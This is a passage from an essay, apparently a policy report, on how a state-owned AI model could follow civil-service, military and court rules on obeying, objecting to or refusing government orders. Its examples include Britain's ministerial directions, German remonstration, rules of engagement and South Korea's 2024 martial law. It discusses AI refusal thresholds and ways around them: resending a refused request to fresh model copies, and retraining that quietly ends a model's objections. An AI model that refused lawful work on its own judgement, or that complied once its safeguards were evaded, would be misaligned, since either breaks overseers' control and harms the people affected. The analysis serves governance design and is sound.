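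Under the rule about binding orders, the model would exclude the five people and search everyone else. It could probably do this more precisely than a human agency if someone told it which phones were theirs. The law requires this after *CASA*, but the result is uncomfortable because the model would be doing to millions of people what a judge had just held unlawful for five. The specification should also cover Supreme Court opinions in other people's cases, which would turn the government's promise into a rule.

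Two binding orders can also contradict each other. One court might tell the agency to delete the records while another tells it to keep them as evidence. None of the three rules settles such a conflict, but Lord Woolf's conditions for delay suggest a sensible response. The model could lock the records so that nobody can use them, and the agency's lawyers could immediately tell both courts about the conflict.

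All of this depends on the court's order reaching the model in a form it can verify. M's solicitor relayed Garland's order to the Home Office in the middle of the night, first by telephone and then by fax. Under OpenAI's ranking, a model would give such a message no authority, and some caution would be right, because anyone could have sent the fax. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make government AI comply with court orders automatically. Automatic compliance would require a channel that only courts can write to. It would also require a quick way to correct mistakes, since Garland was enforcing a promise that the barrister had never meant to make.

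A channel for court orders does not help if nobody has gone to court. In August 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the US executive branch, defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could treat prisoners with great brutality without it counting as torture. The opinion stayed secret until the press obtained it in June 2004. Goldsmith, who ran the office by then, withdrew it. A model that followed the executive's lawyers would have treated the opinion as law for almost two years. Neither of the other rules would have stopped the model, because the prisoners did not know the opinion existed and no court had ruled on it.

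The rule about binding orders therefore needs a default for the time before any court has ruled. If the model could overrule the government's lawyers whenever it disagreed with them, whoever trained it would have enormous influence over the government. If it always deferred to them, a secret opinion could authorise anything. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the Office of Legal Counsel itself needs reform to prevent this. A narrower approach would be a specification that lets the lawyers settle ordinary questions but does not let an unpublished opinion lift a root rule, such as one against torture or mass surveillance. To change what the model does in those areas, the government would have to publish its reasoning or, where publication would expose a spying method, put it before judges with security clearances.

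## How civil servants serve ministers and when they may refuse

Most orders that trouble civil servants are legal, or at least no court has ruled otherwise. An official may think that a scheme wastes money or that a minister's speech stretches the truth, without the matter ever reaching a court. Britain, Germany and the United States all have rules for such cases, which a government could adapt for its AI model. All three expect officials to carry out policies they dislike. They differ in who must sign for a doubtful order and whether the official may still refuse once someone has signed.

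### Serving whoever holds office in Britain

Britain's Home Civil Service employs about 550,000 people, according to *The Civil Service* (Torrance, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must publish a code that requires them to serve whichever government is "duly constituted for the time being", regardless of its party. When the government changes, officials who drafted bills for the old one start work on bills for the new one.

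A 1985 version of the civil service's main guidance, which Torrance quotes, referred to the "duly elected" government, while the 1996 version has "duly constituted". The later wording fits British practice better, since prime ministers can take office between elections, as Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak did in 2022. If a specification told a model to serve an "elected" government, the model might be unsure whether either of theirs qualified. "Duly constituted" also excludes someone who has taken power by force, although a model would find this as hard to check as Anthropic's word "legitimate".

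*The Civil Service code* names four values. Integrity means putting public service above one's own interests, and honesty means being truthful and open. Objectivity means basing advice on evidence, and impartiality includes serving governments of different parties equally well. The prohibitions under these headings are more useful for a specification. Officials may not use official resources for party purposes or knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament or anyone else. Once ministers have decided on a policy, officials may not frustrate it by declining to act.

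An official who thinks an instruction breaks the Code can raise it with her manager or a nominated adviser, and then with the independent Civil Service Commission. Her department must not penalise her for this. If this doesn't resolve the matter and she still feels unable to carry out the instruction, she has to resign. Under the Code, officials should also report evidence of crime to the police or a regulator. A model following OpenAI's Model Spec could not make such a report on its own initiative.

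A leak prompted the guidance that Torrance quotes. Clive Ponting, a defence official, had sent an MP documents about the sinking of an Argentine cruiser in the Falklands War. The judge at his trial told the jury, in effect, that the interests of the state were whatever the government of the day took them to be, but the jury acquitted him in February 1985. Two weeks later the head of the civil service, Robert Armstrong, issued a note on officials' duties. The current version, *The Armstrong Memorandum* (Civil Service, 1996), says the civil service has no "constitutional personality or responsibility separate from" the government. Officials must give a minister honest advice, even when she won't like it. Once she has decided, they must carry out the decision "with precisely the same energy and good will" whether they agree or not.

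A model built on the memorandum would never weigh its own idea of the public interest against a minister's. This keeps power with ministers, whom Parliament can question, but the arrangement depends almost entirely on Parliament doing so.

According to the Institute for Government, the government can rewrite much of the Code by laying a new version before Parliament, without a vote. Only an Act can change the minimum requirements in the 2010 law. Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service, intends to "refresh" the Code. A legislature could divide a model's specification in the same way, fixing a few root rules in statute and leaving the rest to the lab.

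### The minister's written direction

The main exception to the memorandum's rule concerns money. Each department's most senior official, the permanent secretary, is usually also its accounting officer and answers personally to Parliament for its spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets out what she must do when a minister wants something she could not defend.

The accounting officer first checks the proposal against four tests. Spending is regular if it has a legal basis, Parliament's authority and the Treasury's consent, and proper if it meets high standards of public conduct. The proposal is value for money if it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing. It is feasible if the department can deliver it on time with the resources it has.

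If the proposal fails a test, the accounting officer looks for a change that would let it pass, and normally talks to the Treasury. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the accounting officer asks for a formal direction and specifies which test the proposal fails. The minister must give the direction in writing, or confirm it in writing soon afterwards. The accounting officer must then follow it "without further ado".

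She promptly sends the papers to two parliamentary committees, to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, and to a Treasury official. She also publishes the exchange on the government's website, unless the public interest requires secrecy. Even then the same people get the papers, and she tells them when she expects to publish. The result is a published direction, by which a minister overrules an official and takes responsibility in the open. (Some governments can override their central banks by a similar written order.)

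A direction cannot authorise unlawful action. Improper spending also stays improper after the minister has signed for it.

In April 2022 the home secretary, Priti Patel, wanted to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would decide their claims and take legal responsibility for them. The price at the time was £120 million, as Dunton (2022) reported in *Rwanda asylum scheme will boost Home Office staff wellbeing, Patel says*. Her permanent secretary found the scheme regular, proper and feasible in his *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel* (2022), dated 13 April. But he said it would be value for money only if it deterred people from crossing the Channel, and he did not believe anyone could obtain enough evidence that it would. He therefore asked for a written instruction and promised that his department would support the policy as best it could.

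Patel gave the direction the same day. In her *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft* (2022), she argued that costs and deaths would keep rising without action and that it would be imprudent to let a lack of modelling delay the scheme. The Home Office published both letters three days later.

By June 2024 the department had spent £715 million on the scheme and a related Act, including £290 million paid to Rwanda that could not be recovered, according to Home Office figures. Four people had gone there, all voluntarily. Labour cancelled the scheme after winning the 2024 election (Migration Observatory, *The uncertain financial implications of the UK's Rwanda policy*). Britain won a 2026 arbitration over the deal, but Green, in *The end of the failed Rwanda asylum scheme*, calls the win lucky and says more than £250 million had already been lost.

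The direction put on record, before most of the spending, who had made the decision and how weak the evidence was, but it did not save any money. Nobody ever tested whether Rycroft was right about deterrence, because the courts stopped the flights. His checks also missed the scheme's main legal problem. He had accepted that the scheme was regular, but in November 2023 the Supreme Court held that it was unlawful because Rwanda might return refugees to countries where they would be in danger.

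The procedure also has two gaps that a state copying it should close. First, one direction can cover a growing commitment. The National Audit Office (2024) found that by February 2024 the Home Office had paid £220 million and had agreed to pay £370 million in all, plus further sums for each person relocated. Yet *Letter from the Permanent Secretary Matthew Rycroft to Dame Diana Johnson* treated all the payments to Rwanda as covered by the 2022 direction. Second, the Treasury's manual tells accounting officers to consider whether changed circumstances need a new direction, but leaves the judgement to them.

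The other gap is secrecy. The government has presumed since 2011 that it will publish directions, according to its *Ministerial Directions* page. When an MP asked whether ministers had issued any confidential ones since July 2024, the Treasury minister James Murray replied that the government does not publish that information (*Ministerial Powers*, Murray, 2026). The auditor and the committees should know, but the public can't tell how many there have been, if any.

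### Objecting twice in Germany

German federal officials serve the whole people rather than a party, under section 60 of the Federal Civil Service Act. They must generally follow their superiors' orders, but section 63 makes each of them personally responsible for the legality of what they do. An official who doubts that an order is lawful therefore has a duty to object, which German lawyers call remonstration.

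Suppose a journalist asks a ministry for a file, and a section head tells an official to refuse. If the official thinks the law entitles the journalist to see it, he must tell the section head so at once. If the section head insists and the official still has doubts, he must go to the next superior. If that superior confirms the order, the official must refuse the request, and the law frees him from responsibility for doing so. He can demand the confirmation in writing. The journalist can still sue the ministry.

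Now suppose the section head tells the official to shred the file so that a court will never see it. Destroying official records in this way is a crime, and the official can see that it is, so he is not bound by the order, however senior the person who confirms it. The same exception covers administrative offences that he can recognise as such, and any act that violates human dignity.

Read literally, the exception for administrative offences covers even trivial ones. In Germany, crossing the road at a red light is an administrative offence, so an official would have to refuse an order to do it. Yet he would have to carry out a much more harmful order if it were unlawful but not an offence and his superiors had confirmed it. O'Keefe and colleagues would not require an AI agent to obey trivial rules such as those against jaywalking.

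If an emergency leaves no time to reach the second superior, the official must carry out the order at once, subject to the same exceptions, and can ask for written confirmation afterwards. A model could follow this procedure with little adaptation if someone first decided which human counts as its "next superior".

### Protection from punishment in the United States

American law relies more on limiting what an agency can do to an employee. Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), managers may not punish an employee for refusing an order that would require her to violate a law, rule or regulation. Congress added rules and regulations in 2017, after a federal appeals court held in 2016 that "law" meant only statutes. In that case, Timothy Rainey, a State Department official, had complained of losing duties because he refused to tell a contractor to rehire a subcontractor. He thought doing so would break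 procurement regulations.

An employee still takes a considerable risk by refusing. The neighbouring whistleblower provision protects anyone who reasonably believes she is disclosing wrongdoing, but the refusal provision has no such wording. If she misreads the regulation in good faith, she may not be protected. She also has no procedure like Germany's, in which a superior's confirmation settles who is responsible.

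The Hatch Act of 1939 bars most federal employees from partisan political activity on duty or in a government building, and bars all of them from using official authority to affect an election. The president and vice president are exempt. Some senior appointees and White House staff are partly exempt and may do political work on duty if the Treasury does not pay for it.

President Trump has been trying to reduce job protection for officials who influence policy. His first administration created a category called Schedule F in 2020, President Biden abolished it, and Trump revived it in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management issued the final rule in February 2026, and it took effect in March. The office expected the category to cover about 50,000 posts, roughly 2% of the federal workforce, and left the president to choose the posts in a later order. Unions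 have challenged the plan in court.

Agencies can dismiss people in these posts without the usual notice and appeal. The change also affects refusals, because the 2302 protection doesn't cover posts exempted from ordinary hiring rules for their policy-making character. Trump's order requires agencies to ban the same kinds of retaliation in their own rules, but the agency that gave the disputed order would then also judge the complaint. Even for other staff, the president can probably now remove the officials who hear such cases, given the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

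Supporters of the new category argue that elected presidents cannot govern if senior staff quietly obstruct them. Germany accepts a version of this argument, and its government can retire state secretaries and heads of ministry departments at any time without giving a reason. But this group is much smaller than the new category, and the officials below them keep their tenure.

### Three drafts about one policy

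Trump's 2025 order states that employees in the new category do not have to support the president personally or politically, but must faithfully carry out his administration's policies. Most British permanent secretaries would agree with that sentence, whatever they thought of the rest of the order. Neutrality between parties means doing equally good work for either side. None of the three countries also asks an official who is drafting for a minister to be neutral towards the government's programme, in the sense of taking no position on whether its policies are good.

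Developers have good reason to make a public chatbot even-handed about politics, and some governments now write neutrality rules for AI models. But a balanced essay serves a minister poorly when she has asked for a defence of her policy. Testers could check whether a model is neutral between parties by giving it the same job for governments of opposing parties and comparing the quality of the drafts.

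Suppose the home secretary's office had used a state-owned model in 2022 to draft three texts about the Rwanda scheme. The first is a speech for a party rally, asking people to vote against Labour because it would scrap the scheme. The second is a statement to Parliament defending the scheme. The third is an extra line for that statement, claiming that the scheme "could save taxpayers up to £1.5 billion a year". The whole asylum system cost roughly that much at the time, so the scheme could save that amount only by eliminating the entire cost.

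The table shows what a model would do if it followed each country's rules for career officials in an equivalent case.

| Draft | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign speech | Refuse on a government account | Object, and probably refuse because party work is not official work | Refuse, unless an exempt office asks and the Treasury does not pay |
| Policy defence | Write it as persuasively as the facts allow | The same | The same, if it is not covert or purely partisan |
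| Misleading statistic | Refuse, and offer an accurate figure | Object at two levels, then write it if a superior confirms, unless it is an offence | Object, with no clear protection for refusing |

Using the model to write the campaign speech misuses public resources, whatever the speech contains. If a state-owned lab also sold access to the public, the governing party could pay for the same speech itself, provided its opponents could buy access on the same terms. Each request would therefore have to identify the account holder to the model. British ministers also have special advisers, political appointees whom the Code exempts from objectivity and impartiality but not from honesty. A specification could give the model a similar role, in which it may take a party's side but may not mislead.

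Some speeches fall between the first two drafts. A minister who defends a policy in Parliament will usually attack the opposition as well, and a speech that would be ordinary government work well before a vote may be electioneering a week before it. In 1977 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the federal government had broken the constitution by advertising its achievements with public money before the 1976 election. The court allowed governments to explain their policies but required more restraint as an election approached. A model could apply that rule if its specification stated when the restrictions begin.

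The three systems treat the policy defence the same way. The Armstrong memorandum treats presenting policy as a proper part of some officials' duties, and Rycroft could have helped to defend the scheme in public after writing that its value was unproven. A good model would tell the minister privately where her case is weak, ideally before she decides, and then write the strongest honest version of that case.

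The countries differ most clearly on the statistic. British officials may not knowingly mislead anyone, and a minister's direction about spending does not exempt them from that rule. A German official could argue that public authorities must inform people accurately, but a dubious figure in a speech is rarely an offence, so he would have to write the line if his superiors confirmed the order. The British rule is the better one to copy for this kind of task, because a model that deceives the public on confirmed orders could do so in thousands of documents a day.

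Real cases are often less clear than the £1.5 billion line. In July 2024 the new Labour home secretary used a figure of £700 million in a statement to Parliament on the Rwanda scheme. According to *Sir Matthew Rycroft to Nick Timothy MP 16 August 2024*, the sum included the direct costs of the partnership, the cost of preparing flights and the cost of carrying out a separate Act. The figure is defensible with that explanation, but without it a listener might assume that Rwanda had received all the money. A model could include the figure with the explanation, and refuse only if told to write that the government had paid Rwanda £700 million.

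### What does not carry over to a model

All these rules assume the official has something to lose. A British official who resigns gives up a salary, and the minister loses an experienced adviser and may have to explain the resignation. Philip Rutnam, then permanent secretary of the Home Office, resigned in 2020 and launched a legal claim against the department, which drew a lot of publicity. A model's resignation would do the minister little harm, since the lab can start another copy within seconds.

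The model's nearest substitute for resignation would be to decline the task and pass it to a named human official. This would let the model refuse and stay in post, which the British Code does not allow people to do. But the official would then have to do the work and answer for it. An official might carry out a routine order within minutes, so the safeguard would help mainly with tasks too large for human staff, such as reading ten million phone records.

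The legal protection for officials who refuse orders does not carry over to models either. The American statute bans certain "personnel actions", such as dismissal and demotion, which cannot apply to a model because it has no job. The Armstrong memorandum makes some allowance for an official with a fundamental issue of conscience. Whatever a model has in place of a conscience comes from its developer's training, and if the developer is a state-owned lab, it belongs to the government giving the order. Ministers could fairly ask why the lab's trainers should decide what counts as an issue of conscience for the model.

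In Germany, a superior's confirmation of a disputed order relieves the official of responsibility. A model has no legal responsibility, but the confirmation would still be worth requiring because it identifies a person who read the objection and insisted on the order. In O'Keefe and colleagues' prison example, the AI agent forged the doctor's note, and the prisoner had no official to sue. If the agent had objected first and the warden had confirmed the order in writing, the prisoner's lawyer would have had a document naming the warden.

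Copying creates a further problem, because a new copy of a model usually has no record of what an earlier copy refused. A minister refused by one official has to find and persuade another, who may have heard about the refusal. If a model declines an improper request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who sends the request 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one copy to comply. A shared record of objections would mostly solve this problem if every copy had to check it before starting a task and treated a reworded request as the same one.

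Half a million civil servants disagree with one another, and one person's mistaken scruple rarely stops a programme. If every department uses the same model, a mistaken refusal or a mistaken willingness to help appears everywhere on the same day. Ministers would then have good reason to want a quick way to overrule the model. A published direction would give them one without retraining the model, as long as it could not override the root rules.

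The British procedure would also let a model's objections reach people outside the government without making the model a whistleblower. The rules require accounting officers to send the auditor the papers on every direction, so officers do not decide case by case whether to report one. The software around a model could likewise send the auditor each objection and the minister's answer automatically. The auditor would need staff to read them, because a model might object hundreds of times a week, while accounting officers ask for directions only occasionally.

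An official who objects to an order keeps her opinion even if she has to stay quiet about it, but a lab can retrain a model so that the next version treats the order as acceptable. The objections would then stop, and an auditor might conclude that ministers had become more careful. To guard against this, the auditor could keep a copy of the earlier version, give it a sample of recent orders, and count how many it objects to that the new version did not.

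## Rules of engagement and the refusal of unlawful military orders

Soldiers often have only seconds to consider a doubtful order, while civil servants can usually take a day or two, so armed forces try to decide in advance what their troops may do. They issue rules of engagement, which are directives on when, where and how troops may use force, and who may authorise more. Military law also requires soldiers to refuse the worst orders, whatever the rules of engagement allow. A model working for an army would need some version of both the rules and the duty to refuse.

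### Permissions settled in advance

Armed forces keep most real rules of engagement secret, so officers from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States wrote a public set for training, which any country can adapt. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) describes such rules as a mixture of law, government policy and military need.

Rules of engagement cannot authorize force that the law forbids. The law of armed conflict prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians, for example, so no rule can permit one. A government may make the rules stricter than the law for political reasons, perhaps by accepting fewer accidental civilian deaths than the law would tolerate. The mission determines what else the rules must cover, since a navy enforcing sanctions needs rules on boarding ships and an army guarding a camp does not.

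US standing rules of engagement apply to the country's forces abroad unless someone changes them for a mission. The Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy of the 2005 edition, which was still current when the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) came out. The defence secretary approves the rules, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, issues them. Regional commands, such as the one for the Middle East, adapt them. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the heads of these commands report on operations only to the secretary and the president.

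Commanders at every level may tighten the rules they receive but may not loosen them. A ship's captain can forbid warning shots near a ferry route on her own authority, but if the rules forbid warning shots altogether, she has to ask for a change. Similarly, under OpenAI's order of authority, a business can narrow what its users may do but cannot lift a root rule. Unlike OpenAI's, the American rules also require a commander who tightens a rule the secretary approved to report it to him as soon as practicable, so a cautious officer cannot quietly undo the policy.

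The two documents differ on what to do when the rules don't mention an action. Under the Sanremo handbook, commanders must assume they have no authority for it, except in self-defence. Under the American standing rules, they may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted. That default reverses for most work inside the United States, where they need the secretary's permission to use a weapon or tactic the rules don't approve. A model that moved from a war overseas to a riot in an American city would therefore have to interpret the same gap in its rules in opposite ways.

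Rules for a mission generally do not limit troops' right of self-defence against an actual or imminent attack. American unit commanders always keep this right and must use it, although they may limit how individual members of the unit defend themselves. Troops must not use more force than the threat requires. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and under the American rules no list of actions defines hostile intent in every case.

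Although a model has no life of its own to defend, it could help a crew respond to an attack without first checking for mission permission. Someone who wants to avoid asking for authority might then describe their own attack as self-defence. The model could reduce this risk by requiring a named person in the unit to identify the threat and by recording what that person reports, as long as this takes no longer than speaking a sentence.

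### A ship asks for wider authority

Cole and colleagues include sample messages about an invented naval operation. A multinational force is enforcing United Nations sanctions against a country called Alpha. Warships from neighbouring Bravo are harassing the force, and Bravo lets smugglers use its territorial sea. The operation's commander asks the multinational commander above him for two new rules. Rule 20D would allow force against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission, and rule 50F would allow ships to enter Bravo's waters to disrupt the smuggling.

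Each request must explain why the commander needs the rules and what will happen without them. The higher commander grants 20D but refuses 50F because the UN Secretary-General is pursuing a diplomatic solution. The operation's commander then passes the result to his ships. Every message repeats the full list of rules in force, so a captain needs only the latest one.

In the American system, a similar request might go from a ship to a task force, then to a regional command, and then through the chairman to the secretary. Regional commanders can approve some measures themselves, but even minor permissions may need a formal request. In one sample message, a task force asks to use pepper spray because of high crime in its area.

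After the reply, a model on one of the ships could hold the permissions in this form:

| Rule | Action | Status | What the model checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11C | Deadly force to defend units of the operation | Permitted | A named officer has reported an attack or imminent attack |
| 20D | Force against people using force to interfere with the mission | Newly permitted | An officer has confirmed the interference, and the ship is in the area of operations |
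| 24B | Disabling fire at a ship that will not comply | Retained by the operation's commander | He has released the rule for this case |
| 93G | Boarding a suspect ship that does not cooperate | Retained by the multinational commander | He has released the rule for this case |
| 50F | Entering Bravo's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling | Refused | The planned course stays outside |

A "retained" rule is one that troops may use only after a particular commander approves.

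Now a smuggler's ship runs for Bravo's coast. The captain asks the model to plot a course to intercept it two miles inside Bravo's waters and to prepare disabling fire. The model should decline to plot the course and offer to draft another request for rule 50F. It needs a release from the operation's commander for the disabling fire.

If a Bravo patrol boat then opens fire, the captain can defend her ship at once. Self-defence can include pursuing an attacker who remains a threat. The refused rule concerned entering Bravo's waters to disrupt smuggling, so its refusal does not clearly forbid such a pursuit. The captain must decide whether to pursue, and the model should record which reason she gave.

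The handbook's sample reply also contains a mistake that a model would have to catch. Its opening paragraph authorises rule 20C, which was already in force, but the list below it grants 20D. A human officer would probably guess correctly which was meant, and a model might too, but it is safer for the model to treat the new permission as missing until the commander confirms it. Confirmation would take one radio message, and self-defence would still apply in the meantime.

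Software can check a ship's position, the time and whether the right commander has released a rule. The law of war also requires a judgement about whether civilian deaths would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage of an attack, and software is much less suited to making it. Carswell, a Red Cross delegate and former military lawyer, writes that this law is not easily translated into coherent rules of engagement. A permission list for a model should therefore name the person who makes that judgement. If it only lists "proportionate attack" as permitted, the model will make the judgement without anyone having decided that it should.

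### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

A separate American policy covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. Many new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The 2023 edition replaced one from 2012. It added a flowchart of the approval process and a working group to help officials through it, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits.

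President Trump ordered another rewrite on 5 June 2026. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The Pentagon is moving ahead with its plans for using autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it wants the new command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

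On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the directive's human-judgement rule and review process into law. Covered weapons would also need human supervision, a way to stop them, and records of how they selected targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would forbid AI from making any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considers the Senate text's future uncertain.

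The difference matters for a state-owned model because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive without a vote. If a root rule required the model to "follow Directive 3000.09", every new edition of the directive would change what the rule required. Just Security also notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. A new policy could let such a weapon operate without a human, with no change to its software. To prevent this, a specification would have to state what a human must decide and forbid the model to continue without that decision.

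### The duty to refuse

Soldiers start by presuming that an order is lawful. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, a soldier disobeys an order to perform a military duty "at the peril of the subordinate". The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier tried for carrying out an unlawful order can plead that she was following orders, unless she knew the order was unlawful or it was manifestly unlawful, meaning that a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful.

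These rules encourage obedience in doubtful cases. Suppose a lieutenant orders a private to seize a farmer's truck, and the law on such seizures is complicated. If the private obeys and the seizure turns out to be illegal, she probably has a defence. If she refuses, she avoids conviction only if a judge later agrees that the order was unlawful. An army could hardly function if every private insisted on her own interpretation of the law in such cases.

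Nobody will put a model on trial, so for a model manifest illegality would be a threshold for refusing orders rather than a test of criminal liability, and the threshold would be very high. The law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues describe would also refuse some acts whose illegality takes legal skill to recognise. A military model could use the high threshold for most orders and a lower one for orders to kill prisoners or fire on crowds, because a mistaken delay is usually easier to repair than a mistaken shot.

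Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, applies a similar test to defendants before that court. Superior orders excuse a defendant only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful under the article, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes. The article covers criminal liability at trial and does not itself set rules for how a soldier should respond to an order.

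Section 11 of Germany's Soldiers Act requires soldiers to carry out orders completely, conscientiously and at once. They may refuse an order that violates human dignity or has no official purpose, such as an order to paint an officer's house, and they must refuse one that would make them commit a crime. A soldier who obeys a criminal order is guilty only if he recognised that it was criminal or if this was obvious from what he knew. Unlike German civil servants, soldiers do not have to object to two superiors before responsibility for an order moves up the hierarchy.

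This division into orders that soldiers must obey, may refuse and must refuse would be useful in a specification, but the middle group is awkward. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court cleared a major who had refused to work on military software because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. The court relied on his freedom of conscience. A government would have little reason to give its model similar freedom, so the specification should say whether the model must obey or refuse each kind of order in the middle group, or name an officer who decides.

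An Israeli military court gave the best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order after the killings at Kafr Qasim. On 29 October 1956, the day Israel invaded Egypt, Major Shmuel Malinki of the border police told his officers to shoot anyone outdoors after a 5 p.m. curfew in several Arab villages. An officer asked about workers who would return home unaware of the curfew. Malinki answered with an Arabic phrase meaning "may God have mercy on him". The head of Kafr Qasim learned of the curfew half an hour before it began and warned that hundreds of people were still out at work. Border policemen shot dead nearly 50 villagers, including women and children. Some officers in neighbouring villages had the same order but let people go home.

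The court convicted Malinki and seven others in 1958. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a "black flag" flies above such an order, a warning anyone can see without legal training. The sentences ran up to 17 years, but after appeals and pardons all eight were free by 1960. Malinki's superior, who had ordered the curfew, paid a token fine.

A model that only checked permissions might have approved the shootings, because the order came through the proper officers and covered the place, the time and the use of force. Only a root rule against killing unarmed civilians would have stopped the model. The hypothetical order in Justice Sotomayor's dissent to assassinate a political rival would be just as plainly unlawful. Most disputed orders are harder to judge, and South Korea's government gave several such orders in one night.

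### Martial law in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state and sympathising with North Korea. General Park An-su, the army's chief of staff, became martial law commander and issued a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's, from 11 p.m. Soldiers and police went to the Assembly and to the National Election Commission.

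Article 77 of South Korea's constitution allows martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. The government can then take special measures affecting some civil liberties, the executive and the courts, but the article does not list the National Assembly. The president must end martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. The Assembly has 300 seats, so martial law would last only if the government prevented 151 members from voting to end it.

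According to Kwak Jong-keun, who led the Army Special Warfare Command, Yoon phoned him, said lawmakers did not yet seem to have a quorum, and told him to break in and bring out the people inside. Yoon denied ordering the removal of lawmakers. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, gave him a similar order. Yeo In-hyung, who led military counterintelligence, asked an intelligence official and the national police chief to help locate politicians on a list.

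Few of the officers who obstructed these orders refused them outright. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled restricted airspace over Seoul, withheld clearance from the special forces' helicopters because nobody would explain their purpose. Army headquarters eventually cleared them after a delay of about 40 minutes. Cho told his commander that his unit could not remove the lawmakers alone and asked him to talk to the Special Warfare Command. He also told reinforcements to stop before the bridge to the Assembly. Hong Jang-won, the intelligence official, wrote down some of the names, then stopped and did not help find anyone. Military lawyers objected to seizing the election commission's servers, and the counterintelligence teams on their way to the commission never took the servers.

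Others complied, at least for a time. Park put his name to the decree. Police closed the Assembly's gates, reopened them to members for about half an hour, and shut them again after the decree came out. Special forces broke windows and entered the main building, where staff blocked the corridors with furniture. Kwak passed on part of what the president had told him but did not force the lawmakers out.

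Enough members climbed fences or got past the police to hold a vote at about 1 a.m. All 190 present voted to end martial law. Troops soon began to leave, and Yoon's cabinet formally lifted martial law at about 4.30 a.m.

On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court voted 8–0 to remove Yoon from office. It found that there had been no emergency of the kind the constitution requires, and that Yoon had ordered soldiers to bring out the lawmakers. It attributed the Assembly's quick vote to the resistance of citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, treating the sending of troops to the Assembly as the core of the crime. It sentenced the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years and the police chief to 12, and acquitted two of the eight defendants, and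 Yoon appealed his conviction.

### What officers could have known that night

South Korea's Supreme Court ruled in 1988, in a case about police who tortured a student to death, that subordinates have no duty to obey a clearly illegal instruction. On 3 December, subordinates had the difficult task of working out which instructions were clearly illegal, often with little information. The table gives a judgement on each instruction, based on what its recipient could have known.

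| Order | What the recipient could know | Manifestly unlawful at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for martial law duties | The president had declared it, and no court had ruled | No, the lack of an emergency was suspicious but disputable |
| Fly soldiers to the Assembly | The destination, but often not the purpose | Not by itself, since troops might protect the building |
| Enforce the ban on the Assembly's activities | The decree's text and Article 77 | Yes for generals and lawyers, less clearly for a young soldier |
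| Seize the election commission's servers | Martial law can affect warrants, but the military lawyers objected | Doubtful enough to stop and ask |
| Find politicians for arrest | The list included leading lawmakers, and nobody had described a crime | Yes |
| Drag lawmakers out before they vote | The purpose was to prevent a constitutional vote | Yes |

The declaration's unlawfulness is therefore clear mainly in hindsight. Most constitutional lawyers would have doubted its validity that night, but a sergeant could reasonably have left the question to a court. The order to remove lawmakers would have been plainly unlawful even under a valid declaration, because Article 77 depends on the Assembly being able to vote. An officer could therefore refuse that order without deciding whether South Korea faced an emergency.

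Orders given in the hours after the vote are harder to judge, because the constitution required Yoon to end martial law but he had not yet done so. An order to hold a position outside the building at 2 a.m. could still have been part of an orderly withdrawal, but an order to go back in and arrest the members could not.

Kim's delay is the easiest of these responses to copy in a model. He could withhold clearance until someone gave a reason for the flight, without having to prove that it was illegal. A model that controlled the same airspace could require a stated purpose for every armed flight to a parliament, court or election office, and send the request to a named civilian authority as well as the military. This requirement would catch more than a rule against "unlawful orders", because the model would need only a map and the flight plan to know when the requirement applied.

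The rule could also delay soldiers in a real emergency, such as a terrorist attack on a parliament, when they might need to arrive within minutes. The specification could let the head of the parliament or an officer already at the building confirm the emergency, as long as the model could verify who they were. In South Korea, the Assembly's speaker would have been an obvious choice.

Colonel Cho could also stall because his commander, Lee, needed his cooperation. Lee could have replaced him, but probably not before the Assembly voted, about two and a half hours after the declaration. If obedient AI models held these posts, someone planning a coup would face much less delay.

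### A video on illegal orders and what followed

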